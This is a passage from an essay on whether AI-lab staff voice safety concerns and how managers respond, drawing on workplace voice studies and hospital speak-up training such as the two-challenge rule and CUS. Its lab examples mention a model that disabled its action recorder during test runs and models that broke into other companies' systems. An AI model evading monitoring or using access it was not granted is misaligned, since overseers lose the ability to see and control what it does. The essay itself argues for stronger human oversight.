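High pay and the option of moving to a rival lab plausibly give lab staff less to fear than most employees, but there is no direct evidence that these advantages make them speak up more. Someone who wants to keep working on the most capable models also has only a few possible employers, whose staff often know one another. This may be why so many of Movchan's respondents feared blacklisting.

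There is better evidence that lab staff are used to open debate. A Google employee told thousands of colleagues not to launch Bard, and about a dozen people at OpenAI argued over whether to call the Canadian police. These cases show that some employees speak very bluntly, but not how many others kept their doubts to themselves.

Friendly relations with leaders may help less than expected. Morrison also described an inverted U, in which employees speak up more as their relationship with their boss improves, but less once it becomes very close. An engineer who joined a start-up with six friends may find it harder to tell one of them that a project is dangerous than to tell a director they hardly know.

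Losing equity is the best-documented cost of speaking out. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements not to criticise the company or disclose information (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, in Lawfare). Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI.

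The agreements concerned what people could say after leaving, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings inside the company. But they weakened the argument from mobility, because an employee who might lose earned shares by leaving is not really free to leave. Staff who remain also have reason to be cautious, because OpenAI can dismiss most of them at any time and they could then lose lucrative future payouts, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out. Transformer also objected that OpenAI's whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaint.

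No one knows how much this deters people from reporting a fault to their own manager. Forty percent of Movchan's respondents mentioned equity, but stating a fear doesn't show how much it changes what people do. A lab could find out more by comparing how often staff report concerns just before and just after a large block of their shares vests. If equity keeps them quiet, reports should rise afterwards, though some people would also leave at that point without reporting their concerns.

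The effect of secrecy is harder to predict. Rules about who may know what could make an engineer unsure whether they may describe a problem to the security team. But the same rules also reduce the number of colleagues who know about the problem, and Hussain and colleagues' results suggest that each of them would then feel more responsible. There is no direct evidence from AI labs for either effect.

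A sense of racing against competitors could silence people who are not afraid. An engineer may believe that a delay would let a less careful company get ahead, and so keep a doubt private. Researchers call this prosocial silence, which means withholding something to protect other people or the organisation. A study of 33 countries that Morrison reviewed found that it has different causes from silence out of fear. Employees in countries where people accept large differences in power reported more prosocial silence, but not more silence out of fear.

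There is little evidence that racing keeps employees in AI labs silent. OpenAI's executives cited the release date when they answered the two employees, which shows that speed influenced how leaders responded, but those employees had already spoken up. To find out whether others kept quiet for the same reason, researchers would need a survey that included "I didn't want to slow us down" among the possible answers, along with fear, futility and the assumption that somebody else had reported the problem.

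## How managers respond to warnings, and what follows when they do not

Researchers say a manager "endorses" what an employee has said when the manager agrees to take it up. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), a review of 163 articles on what follows when employees speak up, found that researchers use the term for anything from showing interest to putting money into a change. By that standard, a manager who replies "Great catch" to a warning and one who halts a test may both have endorsed it. The studies are therefore better evidence of which messages managers welcome than of which ones they investigate.

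### Critics and supporters

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compares speaking up to change an accepted practice, called challenging voice, with speaking up to defend it, called supportive voice. A warning that the lab should stop a test is challenging voice, even if the person giving it is loyal.

Burris first collected data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. Employees who challenged existing practice tended to get worse performance ratings, while those who supported it got better ones, according to *Upward Communication*, a summary of the research by the Institute for Public Relations. This could be because poor performers complain more, so Burris also ran an experiment. Forty-five business students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They judged the challenger less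 loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to adopt the challenger's ideas.

In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department. Most members at first favoured a plan that looked better but was actually worse, according to Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013). The more often someone argued against that plan, the lower the leader tended to rate them and the less valuable the leader tended to find their comments. This is the most worrying of the three results for an AI lab, because the leaders rated people lower for opposing the worse plan.

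Managers may also give critics less responsibility. NC State University's *Why Do Leaders Like Bootlickers* (2025) reports that, in a field study and an experiment, leaders saw employees who raised challenges as more of a threat and were less willing to empower them. The leaders took support as a sign that an employee shared their goals. "Managers favored bootlickers over boat-rockers," said Kirkman, one of the researchers, in AlphaGalileo's *Employees Who Spot Problems Help the Bottom Line*. A lab manager who reacts this way might leave an engineer who raised a warning out of the next set of tests, where that engineer could have noticed the next problem.

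Other research is more favorable to managers. In one meta-analysis that Bashshur and Oc cited, people who spoke up more also got better performance ratings from others, with a correlation of 0.27. Nieberle and Fladerer found the same pattern in most studies. Burris and colleagues (2022) describe a disagreement among researchers over whether managers reward or punish speaking up. Both sides could be right, because Burris's 2012 studies compared critics with supporters, whereas much of the other research compares people who speak up a lot with people who speak up little. A manager could rate a critic above a colleague who never says anything but below one who praises the plan.

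Much of that research measures suggestions for improvement, which managers are also more likely to endorse than concerns about harm. Burris's results are therefore probably the better guide to how managers at a lab respond to warnings.

### Why a manager might not want to hear

Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) traced some managers' reluctance to self-doubt. In a field study, managers who were unsure they could meet the demands of the job asked for less input, and their employees spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel unsure of their ability as managers asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who offered some, and were less willing to act on it, apparently because they felt defensive. A lab may create this kind of manager when it puts a brilliant researcher who has never managed anyone in charge of thirty people.

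Sherf, Tangirala and Venkataramani (2019) looked instead at managers' circumstances, and argued that managers don't seek employees' ideas when they have little control over decisions and have to concentrate on the short term. A manager who can't change how the lab runs its tests has little reason to ask what is wrong with them. A manager with a release in three weeks also gains little from hearing about a danger that may take three months to understand. OpenAI's executives had the power to delay a release, but they answered the two employees who wrote about monitoring by citing the release date, as people focused on the short term would.

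The two explanations call for different remedies. Training or reassurance might help an insecure manager, but a manager who can't stop a test needs either the power to stop it or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

Isaakyan and colleagues (2021) found that managers were less likely to endorse what an employee raised in public than in private, because public criticism threatened their image. The effect was weaker when the manager and employee had a good relationship. But the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* describes a study of concerns about risk in which leaders were no more receptive to employees they felt close to. An engineer's friendship with a director therefore may not make up for criticising the director's test in front of 400 people.

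### Telling a boss and telling colleagues

The person who hears a warning may matter as much as its content. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013) asked 117 managers and professionals to describe times they had spoken up. When they went to their boss, they mentioned the boss's control over the necessary money or decisions in 50% of cases, compared with 21% when they went to a coworker.

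The researchers then studied 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches of nine credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers. Each branch had five to 15 employees. Employees named everyone they went to with ideas for improving the business. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance.

| Pattern in the branch | Branch's later rating |
|---|---|
| One more of its employees took ideas to its manager | 0.20 points higher |
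| One more employee from another branch took ideas to its manager | 0.12 points higher |
| 10 percentage points more of the possible links between coworkers were in use | 0.16 points lower |
| More of its employees took ideas to managers elsewhere | No clear difference |

The standard deviation of the ratings was about one point, so each extra employee who spoke to the manager was associated with a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. These figures account for factors such as branch size and the manager's past performance. Branches also did worse when employees took their ideas mainly to one or two coworkers, who may be the most respected members of the team but still can't approve anything.

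Branches did better when more people spoke to the manager, but how often they spoke made no clear difference. If that holds at a lab, three engineers who each write to a director once may achieve more than a single engineer who writes every week.

The study doesn't prove that talking to coworkers harms a branch. Staff at a badly run branch may have more to complain about, and a good manager may attract ideas. The link between talk among coworkers and poor results was also weak (a correlation of −0.11, which could easily be chance) until the researchers adjusted for other factors.

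The credit union findings may not fully apply to AI labs, because an engineer at a lab can often repair a colleague's program the same afternoon, while a teller can rarely change a policy. Detert and colleagues wanted the research repeated in workplaces that depend more on specialist knowledge and where some people have more influence than others of equal rank. They also measured proposals for attracting business and pleasing customers, rather than warnings of danger.

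A researcher who posts in an open channel can't tell whether the post has reached a director with the authority to stop the tests or only engineers without that authority.

Talking to colleagues first can still be worthwhile. Where Detert and colleagues could work out the order of events, people had discussed the matter with someone else before 46% of their conversations with a boss and 70% of those with another manager. They often did so to check that they were right or to build a stronger case. A channel of 400 people is a good place to ask whether anyone else has seen a model switch off its recorder. It is a mistake to stop there, as one teller did when complaining to a coworker about a procedure with no intention of changing it.

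The researcher could put the facts in the channel and send the request to pause the tests privately to the person who can grant it. This avoids challenging that person in public and leaves a record that others can add to. It usually makes sense to start with one's own manager, since Nieberle and Fladerer cite a study in which managers liked employees less if the employees had skipped a level. None of this should delay anyone while a model is doing damage.

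Managers should answer in the channel even if the request came privately. In studies that Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed, employees who saw a manager endorse a colleague's idea became more likely to speak up themselves. However, *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* found that people who believed one person's gain was another's loss were more distressed when a coworker spoke up, and distressed people treated their colleagues worse.

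### What makes a message easier to accept

*Say it as it is* (2019), which combined an experiment with two field studies, found that managers are more likely to endorse a direct message than a hint, probably because it is clearer. Later research found that managers also responded better when employees phrased an idea as a question, which made it less threatening. An employee can do both by stating the problem plainly and asking about the remedy: "The model switched off its recorder in four of 300 runs. Could we pause the tests until someone has checked why?"

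Directness also reduces the chance that the two people will remember the conversation differently. According to Nieberle and Fladerer's summary, *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* found that employees got worse performance ratings when they thought they had spoken up more than their manager thought they had.

Politeness helps because managers tend to reject messages they find rude. A polite message can still be casual, and managers found casual wording easier to take in when it came from someone they were close to.

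Credibility and timing help too. Bashshur and Oc described research by Whiting and colleagues (2012) in which speaking up did more for people's performance ratings if they were trustworthy, knew the subject, raised the matter early and offered a solution. Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001) found that people who spoke up did worse in pay and promotions, the opposite of what they had expected. The researchers suspected that some had harmed their careers by pointing out problems without suggesting solutions.

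This advice puts most of the work on the person giving the warning, who often has the least power and may already be nervous. Some of it also conflicts, because an employee can't always raise a danger early and arrive with evidence and a solution. An accounts clerk who wonders why a contractor has access to everything may never be able to design a better permissions system. Employees should be allowed to mention a problem before they have solved it. If a warning is vague, the manager can ask what the employee saw, when, and what would settle the question.

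A lab that responds only to well-presented warnings will favour confident senior staff, hear about some dangers late, and tend to neglect the most disruptive warnings. Burris and colleagues found in 2017 that managers preferred to endorse important ideas that took little effort to carry out. Replacing a faulty recorder takes little effort, but delaying a release by a month takes a lot, even when the delay is important. Employees can use the advice on presenting warnings to improve their chances, but a lab shouldn't make following it a condition for getting an answer.

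### After a refusal, or no answer

In research by King and colleagues (2019), which Nieberle and Fladerer reviewed, employees whose managers turned them down spoke up again only when the manager had explained the refusal sensitively. A sensitive explanation therefore matters even when the manager is right to refuse, because the same employee may later notice something more serious.

A refusal can also make people doubt their own judgement. In another study, employees thought less of their own suggestion after a manager had failed to endorse it. The researcher who posted about the four runs might conclude from the silence that they were a quirk of the test. The silence would be poor evidence for that, since nobody had looked at the runs.

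Being ignored may affect people's work as well as their willingness to speak. Bashshur and Oc report that Hunton, Price and Hall (1996) found output was 41% lower when people's views were ignored than when someone acted on them. This is a single study, and because it compares being ignored with getting one's way, it can't show how much of the loss a reasoned refusal would have prevented.

Asking for people's views and then disregarding them can be worse than never asking. In a series of experiments, Folger and colleagues (1979) gave some participants a say in how rewards would be divided. When the result was unfair, these participants thought the procedure was less fair than did participants who had no say, which the researchers called the frustration effect. The effect did not appear when the result was fair, and other experiments found that people valued a chance to comment even after the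 decision had been made. A new reporting channel could therefore leave staff more resentful than before if they use it, see a danger continue and never learn why.

Managers who agree with a warning can still discourage the person who raised it from speaking up again if they give that person extra work. Newton and colleagues (2024) found that when managers handed an idea back to the person who had suggested it, that person could become overloaded, regret having spoken and speak up less afterwards. Managers at a lab may do this because whoever noticed a problem often understands it best. They should then reduce that person's other work or make a colleague responsible for getting the warning answered.

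One professional in Detert and colleagues' first study tried many times to get a colleague to deal with a mismatch between what the company was building and what customers expected. When nothing happened, this person took the problem to the boss. Someone whose warning has gone unanswered should usually take it to a person with more authority too, since repeating it to somebody who can't act will achieve little.

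According to Nieberle and Fladerer, employees who speak up more are, on average, less likely to want to quit. This may be partly because committed employees are more willing to speak up. But it suggests that when someone resigns after giving a warning, how managers responded deserves more attention than the fact that the person spoke up.

### Resigning and going public

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives warned their company before raising their concerns outside it, as did the six whistleblowers whose cases AIWI examined. For other public warnings from lab staff, it is harder to tell whether anyone inside the company had the chance to respond.

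The 2024 "right to warn" letter objected that staff lacked adequate ways to raise concerns. Its signatories asked for an anonymous process that would reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation, and accepted that employees should use it first once it existed. The letter is good evidence that some staff distrusted the channels they had, but it didn't describe a particular warning that a company had ignored or show how often those channels had failed.

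In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that Anthropic staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". It is unclear whether he had made this case to managers at either company before leaving.

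Two senior colleagues supported Coxon publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Neither post, as Nolan quoted it, was about a manager ignoring a warning.

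If Marks is right, Anthropic's leaders had already heard this general warning and largely agreed with it. Managers' insecurity about criticism would then be a poor explanation for why the company kept building more powerful models. Sherf and colleagues' explanation fits better, because leaders who believe that a less careful competitor will continue even if they stop may feel they have little control over the danger, even though they run the company.

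In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They asked for an industry-wide change that no single manager could have granted. An employee could have signed it without ever raising a concern at work, or after getting a full and honest answer to one.

In November, Axios reported a split between researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, some of those involved thought the labs should pause training new models, while others believed people could keep control of much more capable ones. The disagreement is about how fast to proceed, and it doesn't show what happened to any one warning. It is also compatible with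 Marks's remark, because an executive can be more worried than the researchers and still think it is right to continue.

Speaking publicly may have helped change what leaders did. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also dealing with models that had broken into other companies' systems, and both took steps to pause training while they investigated. Their leaders might have called for more caution even without an employee's post.

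A public resignation shows that someone disagreed strongly enough to leave, but not whether anyone answered their concerns before they left. A lab could find out by asking all departing employees whether they had raised a safety concern, whom they told and what reply they got. Someone other than their manager should ask, because employees who still need a reference from that manager have a reason to soften their answers.

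## Hospital trials that trained staff to speak up and to listen

A lab could learn from exit interviews how it had handled staff warnings, but only after those staff had left. Hospitals have tried to change how doctors and nurses act while they still work there, by teaching them what to say when they see a colleague about to harm a patient. The World Health Organization made "Speak up for patient safety" the slogan of its first World Patient Safety Day in 2019, according to *The ideal-reality gap*, a study of nurse managers.

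Hospitals suit this research because they have many of the conditions that keep people quiet. Their hierarchy is steep, and a trainee who objects to a senior doctor's decision may be objecting to the person who writes the trainee's evaluation, a worry that KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, lists among the barriers to speaking up. Staff also face what APSF (2013), the newsletter of a foundation for safety in anaesthesia, calls "production pressure", which tempts them to cut corners to keep patients moving through. The people who see trouble first often have little authority. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* reports that nurses and other frontline staff tend to know best how a patient is doing from hour to hour, but feel less able than other clinicians to voice a concern.

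Hospital staff also see problems often enough for researchers to study how they respond. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of the 771 who had worked with patients, 88% had had a concern about a patient's safety in the previous month and 69% had stopped a colleague from making an error. More than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. Some trainees must therefore have spoken up on one occasion and kept quiet on another, so they can't be divided simply into the brave and the timid.

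Finally, hospitals have simulation centres, where researchers can stage the same mistake for seventy doctors, using a mannequin as the patient and an actor as the surgeon, and count how many object.

### Three scripts

Much of the training teaches a short script, so that nervous junior staff don't have to find the words on the spot.

The two-challenge rule came from aviation, which developed it in response to accidents. A pilot who has challenged a colleague twice without getting an adequate answer takes over the controls. Medicine has borrowed the two challenges more readily than the takeover, because doctors disagree about whether a trainee should ever take control from a supervisor. KevinMD suggests calling another senior person who can intervene instead. That gives three steps:

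1. Say what you have seen and why it worries you, and ask what the other person thinks.
2. If you get no answer, or one that doesn't deal with the problem, say it again more plainly.
3. If that fails, call someone with the authority to step in.

Suppose an anaesthetist is about to give an antibiotic to a patient who is allergic to it. A trainee might say, "You're about to give amoxicillin, but the chart lists a severe penicillin allergy. How are you thinking about that?" The anaesthetist replies that they are running late. The trainee then says, "Penicillin made this patient's throat swell shut. I think we should use another drug. Is there something I'm missing?" If the anaesthetist carries on, the trainee phones the senior doctor on duty.

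Both of the trainee's challenges combine a statement with a question, which instructors call advocacy and inquiry. The question allows that the anaesthetist may know something the trainee doesn't, such as that a specialist has since ruled out the allergy. It also makes silence more awkward, because people expect a question to be answered.

Nurses in Bihar, India, have used the rule with real patients. In *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care*, a mentor recalled nurses telling doctors that the drug they had chosen would not prevent a patient's convulsions, and that she also needed nifedipine for her blood pressure.

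CUS is shorter. It stands for "I am concerned, I am uncomfortable, this is a safety issue." A nurse who can't get a doctor to come to the ward might say, "I'm concerned about the patient in bed four, because her blood pressure has dropped twice in an hour. I'm uncomfortable leaving her here. This is a safety issue, and I need you to see her now." Once everyone on a ward has learned CUS, a doctor who hears the last phrase knows that the concern is serious, but a doctor who has never heard of CUS may notice only that the nurse sounds upset.

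With graded assertiveness, the speaker starts gently and becomes firmer if nothing changes. One version has four steps, which spell PACE. Here a nurse suspects that a doctor has put a breathing tube into the patient's gullet instead of the windpipe:

| Step | What the nurse might say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "Are you happy with where the tube is?" |
| Alert | "There's no carbon dioxide on the monitor. I think it may be in the gullet." |
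| Challenge | "We need to take the tube out and use the mask." |
| Emergency | "Stop. The tube is in the wrong place. Take it out now." |

Starting gently spares the doctor some embarrassment, and the nurse too if the tube turns out to be fine. But it takes time when a patient without oxygen needs help quickly, and it gives the nurse three points at which to give up. If the doctor answers the first question with a confident "yes", a junior nurse may well not press further. Managers respond better to direct messages than to hints, so a speaker who is already fairly sure should probably skip the first step.

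None of the scripts requires the speaker to be right. The trainee with the allergy chart only has to describe the chart accurately.

### Does the training work in simulation?

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put 40 anaesthesia trainees through a simulated operation that gave them reasons to challenge a senior anaesthetist, a surgeon and a nurse. Instructors then discussed the simulation with the trainees and taught them the two-challenge rule before they went through a second one. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that the trainees spoke up better the second time.

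This encouraging result is hard to interpret because the study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from having already done a simulation. The researchers had also told the trainees that they would have chances to practise speaking up, so the trainees were looking for something to object to, unlike staff in a routine operation. Even so, their scores were lower than the researchers had expected.

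In *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (2015), Raemer, Kolbe, Minehart, Pian-Smith and colleagues reported a stricter test. Between 2008 and 2011 they randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions to two groups. One group took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated case. The other had an unrelated lesson on resuscitation before the case and took the workshop after it, according to the trial's registration as listed by Syfrah. The workshop used a lecture, discussion and role play to teach the two-challenge rule and advocacy and inquiry. During the case, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for an objection, and trained raters judged from video whether the participant spoke up.

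The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how participants responded to any of the three.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably, so the workshop may still have helped. If half the untrained anaesthetists would have objected and the workshop had raised that to 70%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. The result does make a large effect unlikely, so an hour of training probably won't turn a lab's silent staff into an outspoken one.

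The two studies differed in other ways that could explain their results. Trainees expect instructors to correct them and may pick up a new habit more easily than specialists who have worked the same way for fifteen years. Uncertainty about the problem was one of the obstacles that Raemer and colleagues' participants mentioned most. They named having a script as a help, but evidently didn't use it enough to change the figures.

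In both studies, participants were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse, who fetches supplies and keeps the room running during an operation. Fear of authority can't easily explain this, since the nurse had no power over the doctors. O'Donovan and McAuliffe suggested that the doctors did not appreciate the nurse's role. If the doctors thought the nurse's mistakes mattered less, they had less reason to correct them. Similarly, a researcher at an AI lab might readily argue with a director about how to test a model but not question how a contractor handles passwords.

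*Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter and Everett, 2015) tested whether a friendlier boss would help. Trainee anaesthetists worked through a simulated emergency with an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who made wrong decisions. The actor's style was either hierarchical or inclusive, and this made no significant difference to how likely the trainees were to speak up. They met the senior only briefly and as a stranger, so the result may not apply to a manager who has welcomed criticism for two years. But it gives a lab little reason to expect more objections just because a director is pleasant at the start of a meeting.

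Randomised trials are still uncommon in this field, and some answer a narrower question than whether a script works. In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy*, Da Silva, Peisachovich and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 83 nursing students to prepare for a simulation with either a paper case study or an interactive activity. The comparison helps an instructor choose between the two methods, but it can't show whether students who learn the two-challenge rule do better than students who receive no training.

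### Confidence, behaviour and harm

A trial can measure whether people feel more willing to speak up, whether they do so in a simulation, whether they do so when treating real patients, and whether fewer patients come to harm. Willingness is the easiest of these to measure and improve.

*Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections* reports a Swiss trial in which Stutz and colleagues randomly assigned 85 doctors and nurses from several hospitals to learn about operating-theatre hygiene from either a simulation or a video. The simulation group liked their training more and reported more willingness to speak up. Neither kind of training significantly improved participants' knowledge of hygiene or their sense that it was safe to speak. The gain in willingness may mean little, because people who have enjoyed a course may answer every question about it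 generously.

*Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, found two studies in which interns or residents spoke up more after training. In three others, more participants felt able to speak up. In 2020, O'Donovan and McAuliffe compared more programmes and found mixed results. They criticised the lack of objective measures and doubted that education alone could change such deeply rooted behaviour.

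More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’*, a 2026 paper, describes a field "replete with interventions", citing O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review and a 2021 review by Jones and colleagues, among others. Yet hospitals still find it hard to get people to speak up. According to the paper, this may be because staff and trainers don't agree on what "speaking up" means. Hospitals have come to treat it like handwashing, as something all staff should do reliably whenever there is a risk. But speaking up, unlike washing hands before touching a patient, requires staff to decide whether a colleague has made a mistake.

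There is very little evidence about what staff do once they return to the ward, where researchers usually rely on what people remember or report about themselves. The Bihar mentor's account suggests that some nurses use the two-challenge rule with doctors, but the mentor did not count how often nurses missed a chance to use it. Missed chances are hard to count on a ward because an observer would have to know about the error that a silent nurse had noticed. In a simulation, researchers know about the error because they planted it.

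*Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, a survey of nurses, found that improving psychological safety or handling errors more fairly may not be enough by itself to make nurses speak up more. It recommends combining these with clear reporting routes, protection against retaliation and prompt responses from the hospital. A survey taken at one time can't show what effect this combination would have, but the recommendation is consistent with the trials, in which changing one thing at a time has rarely achieved much.

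No one yet knows whether scripts reduce harm to patients. The nearest evidence comes from a study of 31 anaesthesia teams, each with a nurse and a trainee doctor, facing eight unexpected events in a simulation. Teams that spoke up more also did better technically, according to ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012). Speaking up may have improved their work, but it could equally be that skilled people notice more and are more confident about mentioning it. The study didn't train anyone, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

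Testing whether training reduces harm to patients would take a very large trial. If one patient in 100 suffers a certain serious error, and training would prevent a fifth of these errors, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. It would need more in practice, because a hospital would have to train whole wards at a time. Hospitals also tend to introduce training along with checklists and new reporting systems, so even if fewer patients came to harm, it would be hard to know whether the training was the reason.

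AI labs will find it harder than hospitals to tell whether this kind of training prevents accidents. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the accidents they most want to avoid may happen once in several years or never. They will have to judge their training by more frequent events, such as how many deliberately planted faults staff report and how quickly anyone deals with those reports.

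### The person on the other end

Nearly all this training is for the person who has the concern, but a surgeon who has decided not to listen can ignore a nurse who says all three CUS phrases perfectly. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* (Barlow, Morse and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies had identified the receiver as a key barrier to speaking up, but that very few had looked at receivers.

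Another study led by Barlow, *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, asked hospital staff how they would react to a colleague who spoke up. They said a senior speaker would influence what they thought and did more often than a junior one would. This is worrying if juniors often see errors first, though giving seniors more weight is sometimes reasonable because they have more experience.

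The researchers also found that juniors may overestimate how much senior staff mind their speaking up. If so, a hospital could remove some of the fear just by telling juniors what their seniors think. But this hospital already had a programme on speaking up for all its staff, so its seniors may have been unusually receptive, or may have known which answers were expected. People can also react very differently to a colleague's correction in the middle of an operation than they expect to.

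Most published training teaches one profession at a time. Nurses practise with other nurses, then have to use the script on a surgeon who did not attend the training. The study recommends training the professions together, so that each learns how its messages sound to the others. A lab would train security engineers together with the researchers who run the tests. This might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff ask a better question about the agents' message board on 27 June.

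*Courageous leadership* recommends that leaders ask for concerns, admit when they are uncertain, respond without getting defensive, and tell people what happened after they spoke up. Receivers can also practise closing the loop, which means repeating what they heard so that the speaker can confirm it. For example, a surgeon says, "You think we've left a swab inside. Is that right?" and the nurse says yes. Everyone in the room then knows that the surgeon has at least understood the warning. Stevens and colleagues reported in a case study that a team closed the loop more consistently after training, but the 2014 review noted that they gave few data.

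No controlled trial seems to have tested whether training the people who receive warnings makes them more likely to act on a sound one, or to explain properly why they are rejecting a mistaken one. This is a serious gap, because staff at a hospital that trains only speakers may learn to speak up and then find that it doesn't help. A trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train half of a group of surgeons, have an actor raise the same concern with all of them in a simulation, and record who stops to check. The concern should be wrong in half the cases, to identify surgeons who stop for every concern regardless of its merit.

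### From the operating theatre to a chat channel

A nurse who warns a surgeon during an operation can see whether the surgeon has heard, and can repeat the warning seconds later if the surgeon keeps cutting. The others in the room also know that the surgeon hasn't answered.

At an AI lab, much of this happens in writing. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote that the company ran everything on the chat program Slack and that he got perhaps ten emails in his whole time there. NDTV's *Pretty Workable* quotes him as saying that anyone who wasn't organised would find it "incredibly distracting". Readers of a 400-person channel can ignore a post without anyone noticing.

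The two-challenge rule therefore needs a time limit. Everyone in an operating theatre can tell when somebody has ignored a challenge, but a person who raises a concern in a chat channel has to decide how long to wait for an answer, and a polite person may wait indefinitely. A lab could set a default, for example that a safety post counts as one failed challenge if it gets no real reply within four working hours, and emoji shouldn't count as a reply.

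The rule's last step is also harder for AI researchers to take. A pilot can take the controls and a trainee can phone another senior doctor, but most researchers can't stop a colleague's test, and they may not know who can. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had already gone to the top of the company, so a second challenge would have reached the same people.

The biggest difference is how much the speaker knows. The trainee who sees an allergy on a chart knows the danger and what would remove it, and the simulations mostly use mistakes of this kind because researchers need a right answer to score against. Warnings at a lab are often much vaguer. OpenAI's technical report quotes one of the first notes that the company's agents left for one another in May, a request for a missing file: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It's hard to imagine anyone reading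 that and saying they were uncomfortable. If uncertainty held back experienced anaesthetists in a simulation, it will probably hold back lab researchers more.

A script can't help people who see nothing wrong, either, and OpenAI's on-call staff may have been in that position on 27 June.

Scripts are most useful to someone like the researcher with the four odd runs, who was worried and did speak up, but whose post asked nobody for anything. In CUS form, it might read:

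> I'm **concerned** about the new model. In 4 of 300 repair runs, it switched off the program that records its actions, then finished the repair. I don't know whether the model or a fault in the test caused this. I'm **uncomfortable** with more runs until someone has checked, because we can't see what it does while the recorder is off. **This is a safety issue.** Could the test lead please pause the runs tonight, or tell me by 10 tomorrow why they can continue? If I haven't heard by then, I'll call the on-call manager. I've attached the records of all four runs.

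The first five sentences follow CUS, which makes the researcher explain what is wrong and what could happen as a result. The original post left readers to work that out from a screenshot. The request is addressed to the test lead because there is evidence that people answer more often when a message names them. Phoning the on-call manager is the last step of the two-challenge rule, and the researcher announces it in advance so that the call doesn't look like revenge.

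The researcher also admits to not knowing the cause. This is honest, and it makes the post easier to send, since nobody can accuse the researcher of raising a false alarm if the cause turns out to be a full disk. A recorder that stops working is a safety issue whatever the cause, because the lab relies on it to see what the model does. A more cautious colleague might object that "this is a safety issue" is too strong for four runs in 300, but the lab needs the recorder in those runs too.

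The phrase would soon lose its force if people used it for every slow server, and a lab would have to agree on what it means before anyone needed it. New staff and directors would need to learn it. A lab could also test whether the wording helps. It could tell staff to expect drills over the coming months, post warnings about planted faults in large channels, randomly choose which warnings use the script, and record how long it takes someone to start checking. The lab would learn more about its own channels from fifty such drills than from another study of anaesthetists.

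Even a perfectly written warning still depends on the on-call manager answering. Some hospitals therefore give worried staff or families another team to call, through rapid response teams and, in England, Martha's Rule.

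## Hospital systems that guarantee a response

A rapid response team is a group of hospital staff, usually trained in intensive care, who must come when someone calls them about a patient on an ordinary ward. Australian hospitals call it a medical emergency team. Such a team changes what happens after a nurse calls for help, so the hospital doesn't need its nurses to become braver or to phrase objections better.

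In a hospital without a rapid response team, a worried nurse usually tells a junior doctor, who may tell a senior doctor, who may be asleep or operating. Any of them can decide that the patient is fine. Hospitals with a team give all staff a list of triggers, such as a very fast pulse, low blood pressure or sudden confusion. Anyone who sees a trigger may call the team without permission from the patient's own doctor, and the team has to come even if its members doubt the call. Many hospitals also count a nurse's worry as a trigger, so staff can call for a patient who looks unwell but has normal measurements.

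The nurse therefore doesn't have to convince anyone of the danger before getting help, and someone is responsible for the warning as soon as the call is answered.

### The MERIT trial

The main test of these teams is MERIT, an Australian trial that reported its results in 2005. Researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on with their ordinary cardiac arrest teams. They randomised whole hospitals because a team serves everyone in the building. According to *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later reanalysis, the researchers collected data for two months, spent four months teaching staff about the new system, and then ran it for six.

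The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Staff called for emergency help more often in the hospitals with the new teams, but deaths and cardiac arrests did not clearly fall.

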